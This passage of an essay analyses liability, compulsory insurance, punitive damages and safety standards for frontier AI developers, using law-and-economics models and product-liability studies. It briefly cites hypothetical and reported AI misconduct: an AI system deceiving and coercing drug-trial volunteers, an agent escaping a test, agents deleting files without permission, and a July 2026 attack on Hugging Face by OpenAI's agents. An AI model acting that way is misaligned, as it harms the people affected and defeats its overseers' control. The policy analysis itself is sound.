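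In their model, a minimum safety standard raises the firm's level of care because the firm knows no court will accept less. This helps if the firm would otherwise take too little care, but makes matters worse if it already takes too much. The best minimum is generally lower than the ideal level of care, because liability pushes the firm above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one further assumption, which they consider mild.

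Shavell reached a similar conclusion by considering that firms may escape suit or have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. In his example, where firms have $70,000 in assets and victims sue 65% of the time, the best regulatory standard falls from $86.12 to $76 when liability is added. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes the case for combining liability and regulation when money can't fully compensate victims for death or serious injury, as in many of the chatbot suits.

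These results partly answer Weil's objection that regulators know too little to write good rules. A regulator that can rely on liability only needs to identify a few precautions that every developer should clearly take, rather than the ideal ones. One such precaution is to test whether an agent deletes files without permission before selling it to hospitals.

Kevin Frazier supports a federal moratorium on state AI rules. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he thinks it premature to rely on existing tort law while norms are still forming. Kolstad and colleagues' model suggests that the better response to unsettled norms is to keep liability and add a minimum standard. A documentation rule does not set such a minimum, although published frameworks may make it easier to predict what a court will expect.

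### Over-optimistic developers

Liability relies on the developer's own estimate of its risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that this could give the lead to companies that underestimate those risks, because the companies most willing to release a model will be those that think it safest, however irrationally. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

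Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Each would earn $20 million a year by releasing its model and would cause $30 million of expected harm. The developers estimate that harm at $10 million, $15 million, $30 million, $45 million and $50 million. The average estimate is right, but the first two developers release their models because they expect to profit. Strict liability will make them pay only after the harm has happened.

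Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that the law should require important precautions from every company that develops sufficiently powerful models, whatever the company thinks of the risk. Shavell's model supports them if the regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate. A safety standard can then do better than liability, even if firms are certain to pay damages. A documentation rule is a weaker remedy because an optimistic developer can sincerely record that its model is safe. Publishing its reasons would let outsiders find the mistake, but the developer could still release the model.

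Weil replies that legislatures could require developers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising as models gain dangerous capabilities. The insurer would bear part of the loss, so it would make its own, more cautious estimate of the risk. A developer would have to persuade an insurer that its model was safe enough to cover at an affordable price, or persuade investors to put up enough capital to replace the insurance. If it could do neither, it could not deploy the model. The premium would also make the developer pay for the risk before any accident happened.

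This is a good reply, but it does not remove the problem, because developers will look for the cheapest policy, and the cheapest insurer may be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues also doubt that insurers can price such uncertain and potentially enormous risks, and note that some scholars think insurers' ability to make their customers safer is overstated. Weil accepts that his proposal is partly regulation, since it relies on the state to keep uninsured models off the market.

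### Benefits to other people

Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that liability, especially strict liability, could stop developers from doing worthwhile things. A fully liable developer pays for the harm it does to others but receives only part of the benefit it creates. For example, a model might help a scientist make a discovery that benefits millions of people who never pay the developer.

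In the containment example, the agents earned $15 million, the precaution cost $10 million and $10 million of expected harm remained. If the agents also bring $8 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, society gains $3 million a year from running the agents. But under strict liability the developer expects to lose $5 million, so it withdraws them.

Weil answers that governments should reward these benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. An $8 million grant would turn the developer's $5 million loss into a $3 million profit, and the developer would still have the same reason to avoid accidents. Weil considers excusing the developer from liability a poorly targeted subsidy, because it is worth most to the companies that do the most harm, regardless of how much good they do.

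He adds that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would, because some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Strict liability also rewards a developer for inventing a new safety method. Negligence liability offers little such reward, since a court will usually ask only whether the developer followed established practice.

Weil is right that a subsidy is better targeted than an exemption from liability. But a government would have to estimate the benefits developers aren't paid for, which may be as hard to measure as the risks, and then spend the money. Without a subsidy, strict liability could stop some useful projects. How many it would stop depends on how cheaply developers can make their systems safer. If many precautions resemble the one that prevents $20 million of harm for $10 million, liability will mostly lead developers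 to take them, and few will need to abandon a useful model.

Strict liability gives a developer less reason to fund safety research when the results would help the whole industry. Suppose a research project costs $30 million and would prevent $20 million of harm at each of five developers. The project would prevent $100 million of harm in total, but no single developer would save enough to justify paying for it alone. Weil recognises this as a limit of liability and suggests prizes and public funding. A duty to publish safety methods would help the other four developers use the discovery, but would give none of the five a reason to pay for the research.

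## Can liability deter a harm larger than the company can pay for?

Liability can't fully deter such a harm, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. In an example from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would leave him owing $100,000 exactly like one that would leave him owing $30,000.

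Frontier developers have far more money than that, but they could also do far more harm. Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth taking.

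But suppose the developer could pay only $100 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces its expected payments from $100 million a year to $50 million. The developer would spend $300 million to save $50 million, so it would skip the precaution.

The table shows how the saving depends on what the developer can pay. In the negligence column, a careful developer is again assumed to owe nothing, and a careless one to owe damages for any catastrophe.

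| What the developer can pay | Yearly saving from the precaution, strict liability | Yearly saving from the precaution, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $300 billion | $150 million | $300 million |
| $600 billion | $300 million | $600 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The precaution is worth its cost to the developer once it can pay $600 billion under strict liability, or $300 billion under negligence. As in the containment example, negligence gives the stronger incentive, and Shavell finds that this is generally true for companies with limited assets. But a developer with $100 billion skips the precaution under either rule, and a damages multiplier would not change that, since the developer can't pay even the original sum.

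Judgment-proof companies also do too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose the models earn $600 million a year. Even with the precaution, they cost society $800 million a year, $300 million for the precaution and $500 million in remaining expected harm, so society would be better off without them. But if the developer skips the precaution, it expects to pay $100 million in damages and keep $500 million.

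### Why a valuation overstates what victims could collect

In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). This valuation doesn't show that OpenAI could pay for the whole $1 trillion catastrophe, because it applies the price of a small stake to the entire company. The investors would be paying $30 billion for roughly 2% of OpenAI, and nobody has offered $1.4 trillion in cash for all of it.

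The price also reflects the future profits investors expect. A catastrophe could wipe out much of that value just when victims needed it, because customers might leave and governments might ban the model. A bankruptcy court could give victims shares in the reorganised company, but those shares would be worth little if nobody wanted its products.

Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI startups own mostly intangible assets, such as algorithms and know-how, which are hard to sell after a bankruptcy. Their researchers can also leave for competitors, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Data centers would be easier to sell, but a developer may rent them or have borrowed against them. Lenders with a claim on an asset are paid from its sale before accident victims are.

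Shareholders, even rich ones, normally don't have to cover damages that the company can't pay. Trout treats Elon Musk's fortune as a reason to think xAI could pay a large judgment, but that assumes Musk would choose to contribute. Shavell suggests making parent companies and shareholders liable, as US law once did with bank owners. This would help to the extent that they have their own money at stake and can control what the company does.

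Trout nevertheless concludes that companies' inability to pay judgments is not the industry's main problem. He asks whether a company could survive a $20 billion bill, the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would almost certainly survive it, while many startups might not. This is a sensible way to find out how much money insurance would add, but it doesn't settle whether liability can deter a $1 trillion harm, because even those four companies each had net assets only in the hundreds of billions.

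Trout also doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. He thinks they are in a race they believe will decide humanity's future, and that startup founders tend to be overconfident. If he is right, developers might take too little care even if they could pay for all the harm they caused.

### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

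Since no award after a catastrophe could be large enough, Weil would make developers pay beforehand. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been part of something much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The participants can sue for their injuries. Their case also shows that the developer released a system that will deceive people to complete a task, and a more capable system with that flaw might do far more damage.

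In the $1 trillion example, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the harm. At a 0.1% yearly chance, that is $900 million a year in expected harm it would never pay for. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause, such as an agent escaping from a test and doing $200 million of damage. If courts awarded $18 billion in punitive damages after each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $900 million a year, equal to the expected harm it could not pay for.

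If the $300 million precaution halves both risks, the developer now saves $450 million in punitive damages, $50 million in payments after a catastrophe and $5 million in ordinary damages, so it takes the precaution.

Weil would reserve the heaviest awards for accidents that developers would prevent with the same measures that prevent catastrophes, because the plan works only if a precaution reduces both risks. Some catastrophes may not be preceded by such an accident. For example, a terrorist group could use a model to help make a biological weapon before anyone had sued over a smaller attack.

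Courts would also have to estimate the risk. In this example, the right award would be $1.8 billion if jurors put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, but $180 billion, more than the developer could pay, if they put it at 1%. Courts have no past catastrophes to help them choose between these figures. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like a warning of something worse, but an expert witness could only guess how much it should raise the estimated chance of, say, an attack on a power grid.

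The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be lawful if they were much more than nine times the compensatory damages, and that the limit may be nearer one to one when compensatory damages are already large. An $18 billion punitive award on top of $200 million in compensatory damages is a ratio of 90 to one. At nine to one, the punitive award would be $1.8 billion, and the precaution would save the developer about $100 million a year in total, so the developer would skip it.

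Weil's supporters could reply that the Court has sometimes compared the award with the harm that might have happened. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and it barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case. A legislature could avoid this rule by creating a civil penalty, payable to the state, for dangerous near misses. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and the state would still have to estimate the risk.

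### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Judgment-proof companies tend not to buy enough voluntarily. Shavell notes that if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. California and New York generally don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so Weil's two proposals would need a change in the law to work together there.

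Compulsory insurance can cover a harm larger than the company can pay for, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe the company's precautions. If it can, and adjusts the premium to match, the company takes the right amount of care. If it can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any care. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If better operator training doesn't lower the premium, the utility may not pay for it, whereas without the policy it would have had its own $200 million at stake.

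A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this can shut out companies that ought to operate but have few assets. No developer could meet a $1 trillion requirement.

Insurers could not cover such a large harm either. According to Trout, the capital behind all US property and casualty insurance is around $1.1 trillion, and even the most heavily insured companies have cover of no more than about $20 billion. If the developer added $20 billion of cover to the $100 billion it could pay itself, the precaution's yearly saving would rise from $50 million to $60 million, assuming a fair premium that reflects the precaution. So insurance prices alone can't correct the developer's incentives. Insurers would have to require their customers to take precautions.

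### What insurers cover now

Most insurance for AI accidents today is "silent", meaning it comes from general, professional or cyber policies that don't mention AI. Trout reports that brokers expect these policies to cover most of the problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims. Courts usually read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

That insurance cover is shrinking. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that more insurers are writing AI exclusions, while policies that expressly cover AI are still new and inconsistent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes major insurers testing policies for financial losses from chatbot errors, where they can count the losses and identify the victims.

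Catastrophes are harder to insure. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Each policy also limits what it pays for any one claim. Insurers told him that a policy that did cover AI catastrophes, with a limit of a few hundred million dollars, would cost roughly 6% to 10% of that limit each year. He expects that nobody would offer a limit much above $500 million.

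One reason for this caution is that a single fault could produce claims everywhere at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but that the most extreme risks will need an insurer owned by the developers, bonds that pay out after catastrophes, or government support. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in finding the market promising, which makes his view that these risks are beyond ordinary insurance more persuasive.

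### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurers can reduce risk by inspecting their customers, funding safety research, or refusing to cover anyone who doesn't take a given precaution. Cyber insurers, for example, often insist that customers use a second login step. But insurers can also save money without making anyone safer, by excluding a risk or helping a customer defeat claims.

Trout finds that insurers put the most effort into large policies, those above roughly $100 million, and into risks they can't afford to learn about from experience. Studies of environmental insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to make them more careful. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, do best.

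From these findings, he argues that requiring many AI companies to carry $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm would achieve little. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data, while the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would ban the usual exclusions and self-insurance through a subsidiary. If the developers did not set up a mutual insurer, the government would make insurers form a pool.

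Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that insurers will find it very hard to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, as they have with cybersecurity. Trout concedes that the difficulty is serious. He replies that insurers could still charge according to a developer's size and the uses of its models, which would discourage reckless expansion even if it did not reward care.

That reply weakens the case for relying on insurance to prevent a catastrophe. By Shavell's reasoning, an insurer that can't observe care may leave its customers less careful than before. The proposal therefore works only if the new insurer employs people who can inspect a frontier developer and has the power to insist on changes. Such an insurer would be setting safety standards, backed by a government mandate.

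### The nuclear model

US nuclear power has had an arrangement of this kind since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers would not offer reactor owners enough cover. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The act, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065, has four main parts.

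- **Channelled liability.** The reactor operator's cover pays whoever was at fault, including a supplier. After a sufficiently serious accident, the operator also gives up its main defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.
- **Insurance.** The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance, a figure that rose from $450 million in January 2024.
- **An industry pool.** If the damage exceeds that sum, every operator pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a surcharge of up to 5%. Operators pay in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year.
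- **A cap.** With about 95 reactors in the pool, roughly $16 billion is available for one accident. The industry owes nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

The pool has never had to pay. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

A cap of that size would weaken the incentive in the $1 trillion example. If the developer's liability stopped at $16 billion, the precaution would save it only $8 million a year, compared with $50 million when it stood to lose $100 billion. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore proposes a cap well above what developers could pay, together with strict liability and compulsory insurance. He argues that liability always has a limit in practice, because companies go bankrupt. Japan's experience supports his point. Its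 law sets no cap for reactor operators, but after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 the state had to finance the compensation because the operator could not.

Trout also argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. Whether that is true depends on which precautions are available. With $200 billion at stake, the precaution in the example would save the developer $100 million a year, and the developer would still skip it.

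Developers would find it hard to copy the pool too. There are only a handful of them, and five companies would each have to contribute more than $3 billion to raise $16 billion, or $200 billion to raise $1 trillion. The nuclear pool also depends on the other operators still earning money after an accident. An AI catastrophe might lead governments to shut down every developer's models, and the pool would fail because the developers would lose the revenue they needed to fund it.

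The nuclear industry's best lesson may be about supervision. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. Operators also inspect one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Shared costs give companies a reason to watch one another, but the regulator's power to close a plant must have helped, and the two effects are hard to separate.

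Trout proposes that the government insure losses too large for any pool to cover and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. In principle this solves the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays for the expected harm in advance and never needs $1 trillion. A premium covering the whole risk would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer would have good reason to take the precaution. But if officials thought the risk was a tenth as large, the precaution would reduce the premium by only $50 million. Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. A premium that fully reflected the risk would largely remove this concern, but an underpriced one would be a subsidy.

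### Where safety standards are needed

Nuclear operators need insurance and a federal licence, and they must meet detailed safety rules to keep the licence. Likewise, if the law made the $300 million precaution a condition of running the models, the developer would have to take it or stop running them, however little it could pay in damages.

A regulator still needs to know something about the risk, but less than a court setting punitive damages or an official setting a premium. The precaution costs $300 million a year, so it is worth requiring if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.03 percentage points. The regulator can require it without knowing whether the reduction is 0.05 points or 0.5.

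Shavell points out that even if the regulator chooses the right precaution, a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the risk that remains. In the example, the developer would take the required precaution and expect to keep $250 million a year, while society lost $200 million. A regulator therefore also needs the power to refuse permission for a model whose remaining risk is too great.

Shavell adds that criminal penalties can deter people who have little to lose financially. The threat of prison could influence an executive whose company couldn't pay full damages. But prosecutors would need a clear rule that the executive had broken, so a safety standard would be useful here too.

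The case for standards is strongest for precautions that guard against harms no company could pay for. These precautions include securing model weights against theft, isolating agents during dangerous tests, and withholding a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons.

Documentation rules can support these standards by showing regulators which precautions developers already take. But unless someone has the power to require a precaution, a developer can publish its reasons for refusing and proceed without it.

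Better records would not make liability an effective deterrent for a catastrophe of this size either. In the earlier example of the $10 million containment measure, records helped because they let more victims prove their claims. Here, even if every victim won, the developer could pay only $100 billion. The largest state penalty for breaking a documentation rule would add $3 million.

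## What does the record of product liability show?

Steven Shavell's models explain how liability can make companies careful, but he doubts that product liability makes them much more careful in practice. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the benefits of product liability are probably smaller than its costs for many widely sold products, such as cars and drugs. American courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s, and legislatures have since restricted such suits in some industries and many states. Economists have used these changes to study whether liability makes products safer and whether it keeps useful ones off the market.

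### More lawsuits, but no clear gain in safety

Polinsky and Shavell count only the safety that liability adds beyond what companies would provide without it. A company that sells a dangerous car loses customers and attracts regulators, so it has reasons to fix the car even if nobody can sue.

Several studies cover the years when product suits multiplied. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Their fatal accident rate had long been falling, but it fell more slowly after liability rose. John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the fuel tank explosions in the Ford Pinto. He concluded that other pressures, mainly reputation and regulators, would eventually have produced each improvement without lawsuits, though lawsuits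 sometimes brought it sooner.

Richard Manning studied the DPT vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Its makers faced an average of two suits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87, though the vaccine had not changed.

Polinsky and Shavell also point out that for every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. This weakens the argument that liability is cheaper to run than regulation.

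In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that none of these studies measures how safe products would be without liability. Injured customers could already sue for negligence before the 1960s, so the studies of cars, aircraft and vaccines measure only what happened after courts added claims based on product defects.

They also consider aircraft and vaccines poor examples. Much of the technology that keeps a plane from crashing is also needed to make it fly, so its maker would work on safety even without liability. A vaccine maker can choose only among the designs that biology and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow. Failing to detect an effect in such rough data also does not prove that there was none. George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives of large firms for a 1983 study, concluded that liability influenced product design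 more than regulation or reputation did, although it often left firms unsure what to change.

Goldberg and Zipursky are right that this evidence can't justify abolishing liability. The evidence also poses a problem for the ARCH Act and similar proposals, which would extend liability beyond negligence. The studies measured an earlier step in that direction and give little reason to think that it made products safer. The effects of a law that stopped victims from suing AI developers altogether would be even harder to predict, because no study has examined such a change.

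### Pilots who could no longer sue

Reducing a manufacturer's liability can make the users of its product more careful. Suppose a crash would cost a pilot $1 million, and a $600 inspection would reduce the chance of a crash by a tenth of a percentage point. The inspection prevents $1,000 of expected loss, so a pilot who bears the whole loss will pay for it. If he expects the manufacturer to cover half, the inspection saves him only $500 and he skips it, an effect economists call moral hazard.

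The effect of product liability is usually hard to measure, because a change in liability affects manufacturers and users at the same time. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 came close to separating the two effects. It ended most suits against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old. The makers had built these planes long before and could do little to change them, so the act mainly affected the people who flew and maintained them. The 18-year limit already covered about 65% of small aircraft when the act took effect.

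Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. They compared accidents among planes under and over 18 years old, before and after the act, adjusting for each plane's age and model. When owners lost the right to sue, the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The drop was about 13.6% in the published version, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

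Several checks support this result. Helland and Tabarrok got almost the same figure when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the act had passed. When they pretended the act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, although chance could explain this fall.

Pilots also changed their behavior. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds among the affected aircraft, though it was already uncommon. Pilots who could not sue the manufacturer were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

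This is good evidence about users, but it can't show whether fear of lawsuits had led manufacturers to design better planes. If it had, ending liability for new aircraft could cause more deaths than it prevented.

Liability may also have affected safety by changing which planes people flew. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, and some pilots bought home-built planes, which crash more often. Liability probably didn't cause all of the drop in sales, since there was also a deep recession in the early 1980s. But Cessna, one of the largest manufacturers, stopped building small planes because of liability and resumed soon after the 1994 act.

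### Accidental deaths after tort reform

Many states have passed laws limiting liability more generally, which supporters call tort reform. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared accidental death rates across the states from 1981 to 2000, excluding road deaths. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income, age and alcohol consumption.

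Overall, Rubin and Shepherd linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that many defendants sell things that prevent deaths, such as medicines and emergency care, and that lower liability costs make these cheaper and easier to get. Potential victims may also have become more careful, like the pilots. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

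The table gives the estimates for the six reforms that had a noticeable effect in the main analysis. The estimates in the last column allow for each state's own long-term trend, in case deaths were already falling faster in the states that passed reforms.

| Reform | Change in accidental death rate, main analysis | Change when each state has its own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering and similar losses | −3.5% | −2.2%, borderline |
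| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | No clear effect |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | No clear effect |
| Limits on interest owed for the time before judgment | −4.9% | No clear effect |
| Damages reduced by what the victim's insurance paid | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Juries may hear what the victim's insurance paid | +2.4% | No clear effect |

The product liability result, which matters most here, disappears in the last column. When Rubin and Shepherd tried to correct for the possibility that deaths influence which laws states pass, their estimate implied that limiting interest payments reduced accidental deaths by 58%, which is hard to believe. It is also unclear why product liability would affect these deaths much, since 22% were falls and 10% were drownings.

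Other studies also conflict. Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, linked the reforms to about 7,500 additional road deaths, although limits on product liability again went with fewer deaths. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states reformed the rule that lets a victim collect full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. They favor the explanation that potential wrongdoers took more care, which is almost the opposite of the idea that less liability reduces deaths by making safety products cheaper.

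The state comparisons are therefore weak evidence for either side. The aviation result is much more reliable because it compares similar planes and explains what their pilots did differently.

### Moderate liability can encourage research

Liability can encourage a company to do research, because safer designs lead to fewer claims, or discourage it, because new products bring new risks of being sued. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, is the best-known attempt to weigh these effects. They compared manufacturers' research spending with their expected liability costs. Higher liability was associated with more research where those costs were low or moderate, but with less where they were very high. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%.

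Liability was more strongly linked to research into products than to research into manufacturing methods. This fits the idea that companies were looking for safer designs, since courts can hold a company liable for a bad design. But a company that invents more may also face more claims, so part of the link could come from invention increasing liability.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a similar effect when liability falls on inventors' customers. They studied laws that limit the liability of doctors and hospitals, including caps on damages. After states passed these laws, inventors applied for fewer patents on medical devices, especially in fields where patients sue most often. This is probably because doctors who fear lawsuits have more reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. The laws did not seem to reduce the number of the most valuable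 inventions.

Likewise, a hospital that is liable for what its AI agent does has a reason to look for a safer one. Making businesses liable for the AI they use could therefore create a market for developers' safety research.

Liability may still burden new technologies more than familiar ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that courts find innovative products harder to judge, and that a new product can be safer than the old one while creating a new kind of risk. An AI system that misses fewer tumours than a radiologist might occasionally miss one that any radiologist would see. A jury would hear about that tumour, but not about the patients for whom the system did better.

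### Suppliers and the jaw implant

In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, a plastic made by the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them was expensive. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for many permanent implants.

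In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo found that after lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials, patenting of implants dropped sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices. The suppliers' patenting of plastics hardly changed, since implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998, Congress passed a law that protects these suppliers from most such suits.

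The supplier was likely to withdraw because it earned almost nothing from the product and the company mainly responsible for the harm couldn't pay. A supplier in that position can face large legal bills even if the courts eventually rule in its favor.

### Vaccines and no-fault compensation

Liability had a similar effect on vaccines. By the end of 1984, two of the three companies selling the DPT vaccine in the United States had stopped supplying it, and health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. Many parents believed the whooping cough component had caused permanent brain damage. Later research found little evidence for this, so the lawsuits had pushed companies out of the market partly over a harm the vaccine probably did not cause.

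Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a no-fault fund. Such a fund pays victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or that a product was defective.

A parent files a claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturer. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. If it doesn't, the parent has to prove causation. The fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

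A parent who rejects the fund's decision can still sue. But the act protects a manufacturer from liability for unavoidable side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that this protection rules out all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

The fund kept manufacturers in the market and spared families from having to prove fault. But it gives a manufacturer no financial reason to make a vaccine safer, because the tax on a dose doesn't depend on how many injuries that company's vaccine causes. The system relies on the FDA, which must license each vaccine, to keep dangerous ones off the market.

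A no-fault fund for AI would work best for harms that are common and easy to recognise. Officials could write a table entry for files that an agent deletes without permission, because the logs would usually show what happened. An entry for suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would be much harder to write, because suicide has many causes. If every developer paid the same levy, the fund would also need a safety regulator beside it, but no American agency currently has to approve a frontier model before release.

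### How much of this applies to frontier AI

Polinsky and Shavell's doubts concern harm to customers. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, because injuring them is unlikely to hurt its sales. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. The furniture wholesaler in the earlier example is also a stranger.

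Their argument is also weaker for AI than for planes or vaccines. They think liability adds little where customers understand the risks and regulation is strong. Aviation regulators set detailed safety rules for aircraft, but American rules for frontier developers mostly require them to publish plans and report incidents, so lawsuits could add more to AI safety even if they added little to aviation safety.

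The aviation study supports the earlier concern that a hospital that was promised full compensation would use an agent too freely. Pilots seem to have taken more risks when they had someone to sue, even with their own lives at stake. Courts can reduce this problem and still hold the developer liable if they cut the award when the customer was careless, as most states already do.

Liability is more likely to make AI companies withdraw products that earn them little, such as models that anyone can download for free. OpenAI could hardly give up chatbots, so it would be more likely to redesign them, raise prices or restrict the riskiest uses. Companies that supply one input to a dangerous model and earn little from it are also more likely to withdraw, just as DuPont could give up the implant business with little effect on its sales. Congress protected the suppliers of implant materials for this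 reason, and the ARCH Act's exemption for cloud providers makes sense for the same reason.

Because there are few developers, any withdrawal is more serious. When two of three vaccine makers stopped supplying the market, the remaining company could not meet demand. Several companies offer general-purpose chatbots, so users would probably find a replacement if one company left, but a specialised model for drug design or medical diagnosis might have no close substitute.

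AI also changes much faster than aircraft. The average small plane was more than 24 years old when Helland and Tabarrok wrote, and a manufacturer could be sued over a plane it had built in the 1940s. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct or retire it within months, so old products are less of a burden. But once a company has released a model's weights, copies can stay in use for as long as old planes do. The ARCH Act's five-year limit on strict liability for released models resembles the 18-year limit for aircraft, although a developer has even less control over the copies than Cessna has over its old planes.

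The speed of change will also make it hard to learn from experience. Helland and Tabarrok had records covering 367,176 years of aircraft use, with planes of the same model on both sides of the legal cutoff. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and they usually offer the same model in every state. If one state introduced strict liability, a developer would probably make any safety improvement nationwide, so a comparison between states would miss it. If Congress changed the law for the whole country, researchers would struggle to separate its effect from the effect of new models released that year.

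Viscusi and Moore's result suggests that moderate liability would encourage safety research, while very large liability would discourage it. Nobody yet knows which of these frontier developers face, because they have no long history of claims from which to estimate their costs, and no jury has set damages for a death connected with a chatbot. Liability for ordinary negligence is the safer place to start, since courts can award damages case by case and a legislature can add stricter rules once the first verdicts show how large the awards are. Neither market pressure nor strong regulation protects strangers in the meantime, so the case for moving early to strict liability is strongest where they are the likely victims.

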